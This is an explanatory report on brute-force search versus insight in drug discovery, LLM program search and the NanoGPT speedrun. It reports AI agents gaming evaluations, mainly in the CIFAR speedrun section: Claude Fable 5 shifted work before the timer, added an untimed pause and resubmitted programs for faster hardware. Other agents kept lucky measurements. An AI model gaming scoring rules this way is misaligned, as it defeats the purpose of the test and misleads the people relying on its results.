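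The other common explanation is that the industry found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely specify what has run out, and often infer that the remaining drugs are hard to find from the fall in productivity they want to explain. Chemists could make a practically unlimited number of molecules, and there seem to be plenty of unused drug targets. In a 2016 interview in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Researchers doing wrong things more efficiently*, Scannell said that either discoveries are running out or researchers are choosing the wrong methods, and that the less one believes one explanation, the more one must believe the other. His later essay links the two by arguing that the diseases with good tests were the easy ones, so curing them left harder diseases with worse tests.

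Annual drug approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, and this partial recovery is the best evidence that validity matters. Many of the new drugs treat rare diseases or cancers with a simple genetic cause, where researchers can use laboratory models with the same fault as the patients. Common diseases with many causes have benefited much less. Better tests would produce this pattern, but regulators often accept smaller trials for rare diseases, which would also help. The recovery is small compared with the earlier fall, and the new drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients.

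So the evidence supports validity as one large cause among several. It much more strongly supports the narrower claim that testing far more candidates did not stop the cost of a drug from rising.

### Choosing which molecules to test

Companies can also try to make each attempt better. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes a laboratory robot, Eve, that chooses its own experiments. Eve tested compounds on yeast cells, some engineered to depend on an enzyme from a parasite and others on the human version. A promising compound stops the yeast with the parasite enzyme from growing but doesn't affect the yeast with the human one.

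Ordinary screening tests every compound in a library in order. Eve tests a random part of the library, fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, and then picks the next batch, favouring compounds with high predicted activity and those with the most uncertain predictions. To compare the two methods over thousands of cycles, Williams and colleagues had Eve test all 14,400 compounds in a library, then simulated guided searches using the recorded results. They weighed the savings from leaving compounds untested against the cost of missed hits and extra cycles. Against an enzyme from a malaria parasite, testing between a third and a half of the library cost the least.

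Guidance therefore saved at least half of the tests, and Williams and colleagues expected it to save more in larger libraries. A twofold or threefold saving is modest, because in the worked example above it takes twenty times as much screening to make up for a 0.1 drop in validity. Guidance also doesn't correct errors in the yeast test, which both methods use. Williams and colleagues single out the discovery that TNP-470, a former candidate cancer drug, strongly inhibits the malaria enzyme. That discovery came from testing every compound in a smaller library of about 1,600 known drugs.

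*DrugGym* (Retchin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a later step, in which chemists turn a weakly active molecule into a usable one by repeatedly changing its structure. A program searches for a molecule that binds tightly to a protein involved in leukaemia and is soluble enough, without being too fatty, to work as a pill. Each round, the program proposes variants of its best molecules, then simulates making and measuring some of them. It can also score the variants with a predictive model first and make only the most promising.

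With a budget of 200 molecules, 7% of simulated projects succeeded without scoring, compared with 73% when the program scored 20 variants for each molecule it made. The accuracy of the scores mattered just as much. The simulation expresses binding as the concentration of the drug needed to block the protein. When predictions of that concentration were typically off by a factor of about three, 51% of projects succeeded within 100 molecules, compared with 1% when they were typically off by a factor of 100.

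The projects with poor predictions nearly caught up once they could make 1,600 molecules. Brute force could compensate for poor predictions because the simulated laboratory measurement is correct by design. A poor predictor wastes attempts, but the measurement still identifies a good molecule once the project has made one. In Scannell and Bosley's model, the error is in the test used for the final selection, and extra attempts recover much less of the loss.

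The number of molecules needed also depended on how boldly the program changed them. It reached a 95% success rate after about 2,600 molecules with restrained changes and a little variety, and after about 9,400 with nearly random changes. All these figures depend on a calculation of how well a molecule fits into the protein, which replaces laboratory tests but is a poor guide to real binding. A molecule that meets the goal in *DrugGym* has also not yet been tested in animals or patients.

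### Drugs found with AI

Clinical trials now provide some evidence on whether AI has changed drugs' chances of success. Phase 1 trials check a drug's safety and dose in a small group of people, and phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in patients. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises a count by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1 but only four of ten in phase 2. The phase 1 rate of about 87% is well above the historical 40% to 65% cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a September 2026 review. The phase 2 rate is about average, though with only ten drugs the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%.

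Another recent review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, explains the difference by what each phase tests. Phase 1 results depend mostly on the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs and breaks it down. Phase 2 results depend on whether the target matters in the disease. On this reading, AI has become good at designing molecules but has not yet made researchers better at choosing which proteins to target. Selection may also explain part of the phase 1 advantage, since most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

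Individual results are mixed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics's AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. Recursion Pharmaceuticals found limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

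These numbers are small, but they fit the longer history. So far, AI has improved the supply of candidates more than it has improved tests of whether a target matters in patients, and a search is limited by how well it can evaluate candidates. AI could improve those tests too, by predicting human results directly, but it would need reliable data linking laboratory measurements to results in patients. Scannell considers the existing data poor for the diseases that remain, for the same reason that the tests are poor.

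Companies also have weak incentives to build better tests. They can patent a new molecule, but once a new disease model has led to a drug that works in an early trial, competitors can pursue the same mechanism without paying for the model. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, chosen with cell and animal models that nearly everyone involved believed to be inadequate.

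## Searching for programs with language models: do clever methods beat random sampling?

In a search over programs, each attempt is a program that a computer can run and score in seconds, without the unreliable tests that hold back drug discovery. These searches therefore show what many attempts can achieve when testing is fast and, for some problems, exact.

### Before language models

In neural architecture search, researchers list some building blocks for a neural network, and a program combines them into networks, trains each one, and scores it on data kept aside from training. Some projects guided the search with reinforcement learning and others with evolutionary methods. Li and Talwalkar then showed that random search, which picks combinations without using earlier scores, often did about as well.

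People had helped random search by filling the search space with sensible designs. *AutoML-Zero* (Real and colleagues, 2020) removed most of that help by building whole learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered the better programs, rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. Random search did far worse on the harder tasks because working algorithms are so rare in that space.

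### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write the programs. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest set of points on a grid, with three positions in each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to check one by one.

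People first write an evaluator and the skeleton of a program. For cap sets, the skeleton adds one point at a time, always taking the point with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch changes only the function that sets the priorities, which at first treats all points alike. It then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks two earlier programs, favouring short ones with high scores, and asks the language model to write the next version.
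2. A computer runs the new program and discards it if it takes too long, uses too much memory or gives an invalid answer.
3. The evaluator scores what is left, here by the size of the set that the program builds.
4. The program joins one of several separate populations, called islands, which supply the examples for later rounds. From time to time the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a top program from one of the others.

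Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from a fast model rather than a slower, better one. In eight dimensions, they found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known set of its kind.

The search also raised the best lower bound on a number that describes how quickly cap sets can grow with the dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. Looking only for solutions with that symmetry raised the bound much further. This larger gain relied on brute force to produce the clue and on human insight to narrow the search.

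AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite much more code. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system samples earlier programs and prompts, has language models propose changes, compiles and scores the results, and returns only the top-ranking correct programs to its database. It may also keep the best program of each kind, such as short and long ones, so that one family doesn't take over. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues note in *AgentDiscover* (2026) that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems.

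Setting up a program search can take a lot of human effort. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Two simple rivals

A discovery shows that a system works as a whole, but not which parts it needs. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two much simpler methods. Plain sampling gives a language model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks the model for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, and includes them and their scores in the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts over with no earlier programs. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model.

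Their main opponent was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each method had $20 of access to Google's Gemini 2.5 models for each of nine mathematical problems. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and sequential sampling on six. Four of the problems show how much the gaps varied:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
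|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a unit square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle formed by any three of 11 points (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

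AlphaEvolve's results are only a reference point, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Still, the last row shows a limit of the simple methods. All three $20 searches ended far below 592, the best known answer before AlphaEvolve. Language models that start from scratch rarely extend the kind of construction behind that answer.

Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of the nine comparisons. But other tasks gave similar results. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems that call for quick approximate solutions, such as scheduling. In ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a purpose-built system called AIDE on six, but plain sampling matched or beat it on only two. Showing the model earlier programs seems to help there, even without selecting the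 best ones.

### Changing the problem

The largest gain in the study came from restating a problem. The uncertainty inequality limits how tightly a function and its frequency spectrum can both be confined. Mathematicians had found a bound of 0.3523 using functions described by three numbers. AlphaEvolve searched the same functions and lowered the bound to 0.3521, as did all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tried. They then allowed functions with more terms and rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, plain sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the earlier one from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

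Shrinking a search space had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at the same total, 2.514. In cases like these, the search space limits how good a result can be, and even simple methods can reach that limit.

Expert hints may also matter. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes advice such as putting larger circles near the centre. The system found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three runs with a bare prompt. This is weak evidence, because four successes in six runs would split this way one time in five even if hints made no difference. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because the developers had written them to correct ShinkaEvolve's mistakes.

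### Noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues also searched for agent designs, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. They scored each design three times on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, then tested the winners on the 2025 competition. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only about 5 points for a simple handmade design that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The handmade design also beat every winner.

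The searches had largely selected lucky results. The researchers estimate that it takes more than 60 repetitions to reduce the standard deviation of a design's score to half a point, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three repetitions. The best of 50 equally good designs would then score about 5 points too high by luck alone, which is roughly the extra drop in the winners' scores.

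The winning designs from ShinkaEvolve and plain sampling were practically tied after ten new evaluations of each. When the researchers retested plain sampling's leading candidates more thoroughly before choosing one, they got a better design. It did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

### Evidence for guided search

Other studies compare guided searches with each other. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search recipes on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million samples. No recipe reliably beat their baseline, greedy hill-climbing, which always asks the model to improve the best program so far. The full recipe of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, came last. The top recipe's lead was well within what luck could produce among 30 candidates, though it looked clear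 when that recipe was considered alone. Hill-climbing uses feedback at every step, so these results provide little evidence about plain sampling.

Early feedback helped in dividing a budget among runs. Gupta and colleagues simulated starting 12 runs with various recipes and dropping the weakest at three checkpoints until one was left. This approach scored 85.8% on average, compared with 84.4% for spending the same budget on five complete hill-climbing runs.

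Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, giving each the same language model and 100 experiments per run. They measured improvement as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. A greedy hill-climber averaged 0.192, and an elaborate tree search, which can go back and develop several earlier attempts, averaged 0.193. An agent that drew up its ideas in advance and carried no lessons from one to the next averaged 0.132, level with a different tree search. Feedback is therefore probably valuable, but using it in a sophisticated way does not guarantee better results.

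Zou and colleagues found that hill-climbing did best on tasks where many small changes helped, and stalled where few did. They built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once it stops improving, and it averaged 0.208. But they designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks, so it needs testing on new ones.

Some search designs seem better than others. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. AgentDiscover replaces the fixed search rule with an agent that looks through a database of past attempts, runs its own experiments and decides what to try next. One task was to reduce the number of steps a simulated chip needs for a calculation. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 steps with $25 of model use, while the best of four rivals was at 1,098 after $118.

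Farahbakhsh and colleagues present this as a case of Sutton's bitter lesson, because a search rule chosen in advance is a form of built-in human knowledge. They did not compare their agent with plain sampling. The agent also tests ideas privately before submitting them, so part of its advantage may come from making more attempts than the official count includes.

The most direct evidence for guided search comes from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system prompts a language model for research ideas, turns them into code and runs the experiments on many chips at once. In each round, the model sees earlier ideas and their results, combines the successful ones and proposes others meant to be entirely new.

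One experiment compared this search with plain sampling from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Both methods tried 80 ideas per round for three rounds. They performed about equally in the first round, and the guided search was clearly ahead from the second round on. This comparison matters most here, although it covers only one model, one task and 240 ideas.

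Over ten rounds of search, results kept improving with Claude Opus 4.5 but soon levelled off with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a second task, the system looked for better ways to train a model to solve mathematics problems, and raised the model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. Much of the gain came from a simpler training formula and careful tuning. The researchers chose the winning method by its score on the same test used to report its accuracy, so its 0.6-point lead over the student means little.

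Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to propose better ideas. The average idea improved but the best one didn't. Training made the proposals safer and less varied. On the speedrun task, two safe ideas made up 51 of the first 128 proposals and 119 of the last 128.

### When a search learns the test

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, first built an agent that had to follow the scientific method. The agent wrote a hypothesis, predicted a score, changed the code, ran the test and explained any difference from the prediction. Its task was to write an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the agent's algorithm scored 0.842 and STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803. The agent's algorithm also ran eleven times as fast as STREME.

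Smith then ran ten versions of the agent, most of them with some part removed, ten times each, and compared them with the best of 15 fresh attempts by the same model, made with no memory of earlier ones. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the fresh attempts. The version that used the complete scientific method did worse than they did while using seven to eight times as much text. The simplest version, which showed the model only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its last attempt, performed clearly best.

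Even that advantage disappeared on new data. The simplest version averaged 0.89 on the 15 artificial test cases that guided the search, compared with 0.85 for the best of 15 fresh attempts. On 53 sets of real DNA, its best algorithm scored 0.874 and the best fresh attempt scored 0.876. In one run of another version, the score on real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the agent kept improving its score on the artificial cases.

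Plain sampling could go wrong in the same way. In one pool of fresh attempts, picking the top scorer from a larger number gave worse results on real data, because one bad algorithm did extremely well on the artificial cases. This is one researcher's study of one problem with one model, and it compares the best algorithms after the fact. But it suggests that a guided search can look better than sampling partly because it fits the test cases more closely.

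Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a related weakness in several evaluators from earlier work, which gave high scores to programs that had not solved the intended problem. When they corrected the evaluator for a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover's score fell from 0.926 to 0.795, and its lead over the next-best system shrank from 0.103 to 0.016.

### Random sampling from a trained model is not blind search

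A blind search would type characters at random. There are about 10^593 ways to type 300 characters on an ordinary keyboard, and almost none of them is a working program. When Claude models proposed ideas for the speedrun task and wrote the code for them, more than 90% of the programs ran successfully. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code and mathematics, which makes each attempt far more likely to work. By the definition used here, that knowledge counts as insight, even if the model gained it in training and nobody supplied it for the specific problem.

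When plain sampling matches an elaborate search, the search method is adding little to the knowledge already in the language model. This doesn't show that brute force works without such knowledge. In AutoML-Zero, which had no language model, guided search did much better than random search.

Smith goes further, arguing that these searches only extract what training put into the model. But Smith judges what a model already contains by the best of many samples from it, so anything the model might produce by chance could count as already there. The 512-point cap set was new to mathematics, so a model's samples can include results that nobody knew before.

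Plain sampling was also competitive at modest budgets. Larger budgets may favour searches that build on partial successes, most likely on tasks such as the sphere problem and the machine learning competitions. Gideoni and colleagues still expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work, with experiments costing hundreds of dollars each, in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

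If a search's success depends mostly on the model, a developer can improve the search by swapping in a better model, without any new idea about how to search. The improvement could be sudden, because simple search loops like these are easy to build and developers can have them ready before the new model is available.

People still chose the search spaces and evaluators in all of these studies, and in the one problem where Gideoni and colleagues improved the formulation, this made more difference than the search rule. That improvement, allowing a few more terms in a formula, is a fairly routine idea that a language model could plausibly suggest. But restating a problem usually means changing the evaluator, and AgentDiscover, for example, keeps its evaluator out of the agent's reach to prevent cheating. An agent allowed to restate the problem would need a separate check that it was still solving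 the original one.

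## The NanoGPT speedrun: what people and agents achieve for the same money

Studies of program search seldom show what people would have achieved with the same budget. The NanoGPT speedrun makes that comparison possible, because volunteers have worked on one well-defined problem in public since May 2024. They compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss on unseen text falls to 3.28, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants can change the model's design, the training method and the code, but not the chips or the target.

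METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 people up to March 2026. Over that time, training time fell from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. By the end of October the record was 6.7 seconds.

METR also sorted the 77 records by how deep the idea behind each one was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as installing a newer library or adapting a known technique, together made training about 21 times as fast. Speedups multiply, so the deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. But many of the shallow and moderate gains depended on insights from outside the contest. Techniques that contestants imported unchanged made training 6.7 times as fast, while ideas invented for the speedrun made it only 1.6 times as fast.

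Later progress came from small changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, from October 2025, lists 16 that each saved between half a second and four seconds.

The best-known invention from the contest is Muon, which set the third record in October 2024. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most of the weights are in large matrices, and an ordinary update to a matrix is much stronger in some directions than in others. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong. Doing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a faster approximation. One version replaces each strength x with 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵ in every round. Over five rounds, a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00, while a strength of 1 stays at 1.

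Muon cut the speedrun's training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The speedrun model started with 124 million weights. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, and GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion.

### What a 1% gain costs

AI systems have improved on the speedrun's records too. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) ran a search similar to AlphaEvolve over about 900 programs and cut the time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, mainly by storing some matrices with less precision. A system from the company Recursive later cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. Four of the official records up to March 2026 credit an agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as deep,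 although one agent found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the code ignore a setting. Nobody disclosed what those four agents cost to run.

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person make the same progress. Agents tend to make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

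To estimate how much work the human gains took, METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 records between them. They recalled spending 142 hours on six of those records, which together gave a 9.8% gain. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and scaled its figures up because they were lower than the contestants' own. The final estimate was about 16 hours of work per 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

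Most of this time went into ideas that failed. One contestant tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the only one that worked was a new form of attention, which cut training time by 3.1%. One of the two said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

The $2,500 figure is very uncertain. It leaves out the research papers that contestants drew on and the about 500 hours that one contestant spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas.

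METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and most of the money went on experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because those agents had only been selecting lucky measurements. The other four models made real gains, though smaller than their first scores suggested, and had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

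Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and gained about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and gained about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed these two agents' findings and would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which the agent found by studying how long each step took. But most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 programs were variations on a few settings. The maintainer rejected tricks that only worked right at the target loss, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of it.

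The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The measured gains of 1% to 1.5% don't depend on that estimate, so they are more reliable.

### Why a second run adds little

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, it might seem that running it twice would double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain why it doesn't by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left is

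λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose an agent is able to find only 30% of the possible improvements, and one run finds 86% of those. The first run then finds 26% of all the improvements, and a second run with the same budget adds less than 4 percentage points. More runs can never take the total past 30%, because the agent has no chance of finding the rest. People, by contrast, keep finding the same fraction of what is left for each dollar they spend.

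A better model can find harder improvements. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect a burst of progress when developers first apply a new model to a problem, followed by a plateau, though frequent releases may make the bursts and plateaus hard to distinguish. They don't account for the possibility that one discovery makes others possible, as Muon did. A later variant called NorMuon cut training time by another 0.6%, and a better approximation for evening out the updates saved 0.3%.

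The AI company Prime Intellect has tested how far newer models can reach. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun in which contestants change only the optimizer and related settings, and try to reach the target in the fewest training steps. The agents started from 3,290 steps and had no internet access. The best human result was 2,600. These are some of the best runs from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

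| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours | Steps needed at the end | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of at least three runs, so the smaller gaps in the table could be luck. The lead of Fable 5 and Opus 5 over most other models is too large to be luck. It remained when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, so these two gained more per experiment.

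Most of the models had similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or after a crash caused by their own mistake. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas once the rest of the program had changed. When single changes stopped helping Fable 5, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

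Even so, the winning changes all resembled published methods, and no run produced a fundamentally new one. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents that could read contestants' published ideas beat the human record at the time by 60 steps. They could not improve on the baseline when every idea had to be new. These results show that agents can catch up with human research quickly, but they give much less evidence that agents can go beyond it.

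### A real gain and a false one

Fable 5 did set a record in a similar contest, the CIFAR speedrun, which measures how long a single chip takes to train a network that classifies small images with 94% accuracy. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs of 100 million tokens. Fable 5 lowered the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. The other two models did not beat the previous record.

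Fable 5 set the record by starting the training on shrunken images, which take less computation, and moving to full-size ones later. Contestants in larger image-recognition contests had long used this technique, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR speedrun. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed the same idea but dropped it because it wrongly believed that earlier record-holders had already used it.

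The official timer had shown a 22% improvement for Fable 5. Much of the difference came from specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a scoring rule while defeating its purpose. The agent moved some of the work to before the clock started, and added an untimed 60-second pause so that the chip could cool down and run faster. It also resubmitted near-identical programs to try to get a faster machine. In several runs, it used these tricks after it had declared its work finished and received an automatic message to continue. An agent that has run out of real improvements but still has a budget may use its remaining attempts to look for faults in the evaluator.

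### Smooth averages and sudden steps

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how agents improve over at least 12 hours of work on 134 tasks, from software engineering to formal proofs. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

S_max is the ceiling that the agent's score approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that ceiling, and β sets how steep the rise is. If β is 1, the agent reaches 75% of the ceiling after three times t_mid. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the average score over the rest of the 12 hours to within one point out of 100.

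Progress on single tasks was far less regular, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks. One agent submitted 224 attempts at reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. A smooth average is therefore little help in predicting when an agent will succeed at a particular task, including a dangerous one.

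*EdgeBench* also compared one long run with repeated fresh starts. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after 12 continuous hours, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. Restarting discards what the agent has learned about the task. Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where models began at similar levels, the improvement in two hours grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. A larger share of later models' submissions beat their previous best score, so this growth did not come only from making more attempts.

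Progress on the speedrun looked smooth from early 2025 to April 2026. No single change cut the training time by more than 8%, and METR found that the human cost of a 1% gain stayed nearly constant. This steadiness was one reason METR considered the contest suitable for measuring expenditure horizons.

Then, on 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a cut in training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The method looks up hints for the model using n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. All the other improvements since the start of 2025 had made training about 5.4 times as fast, and this one made it six times as fast again. At $2,500 for each 1%, a gain of that size should have taken about $440,000 of human work, more than METR estimated for the whole contest up to April.

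A record from early 2026 had already used an early version of this idea, giving the model extra information about pairs of tokens. It was one of many small gains, and nothing in the record times suggested that developing the idea further would produce a much larger one. A long run of small improvements is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be small.

A jump in the speedrun is not necessarily a jump in AI capability, though. N-gram hints may help much less in a large model, which has enough training to learn common phrases by itself. Muon was the contest's most important idea, but its 21% gain was smaller than the 30% that contestants got by switching to a new attention library. Its value became clear only when developers tried it on models thousands of times larger, which the speedrun's evaluator cannot do.

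## Agents asked to invent a training method

The agents in the speedrun mostly adapted methods that people had already published. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a test called InnovationEval to find out whether agents can invent a method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a new post-training technique that works as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Post-training is the stage in which developers take a model that can already predict text and train it further, for example to solve problems. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 3,000 hours on one AI chip, and no internet access.

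### The technique to match

SDPO addresses a weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight programs pass their tests, scoring 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so every token in the two good programs gets a weight of +0.75 and every token in the six bad ones gets −0.25. Training makes tokens with positive weights more likely and tokens with negative weights less likely. A bad program may contain only one mistake, but GRPO penalises all of its tokens equally. If all eight programs fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

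SDPO makes the model its own teacher. After an attempt, the model receives feedback, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same question. It then rereads its original answer with the feedback in view and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. The weight of a token is

ln(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback).

In one example, a small model called Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its code included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the mistaken token a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after. The token's weight is then ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have weights near zero. Training therefore corrects the mistake and leaves most of the answer unchanged.

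*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competitive programming problems. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, the averages were 70.2% and 66.6%.

SDPO takes little new code because it mainly replaces the formula for the weights. But it rests on the insight that a model can often recognise a mistake it could not avoid. Hübotter and colleagues picked programming problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a success. Training on a single problem with SDPO while trying to solve it was as likely to find a solution as plain repeated sampling with three times as many attempts. GRPO would not help with such a problem until the model had solved it once.

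### What the agents found

Only GPT-5.6 Sol made a real improvement. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But the method slowed training, and when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only legitimate changes, the figure fell to 15%. In programming, where SDPO gained 7.6 points, that would be about one point. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part from earlier methods it had access to.

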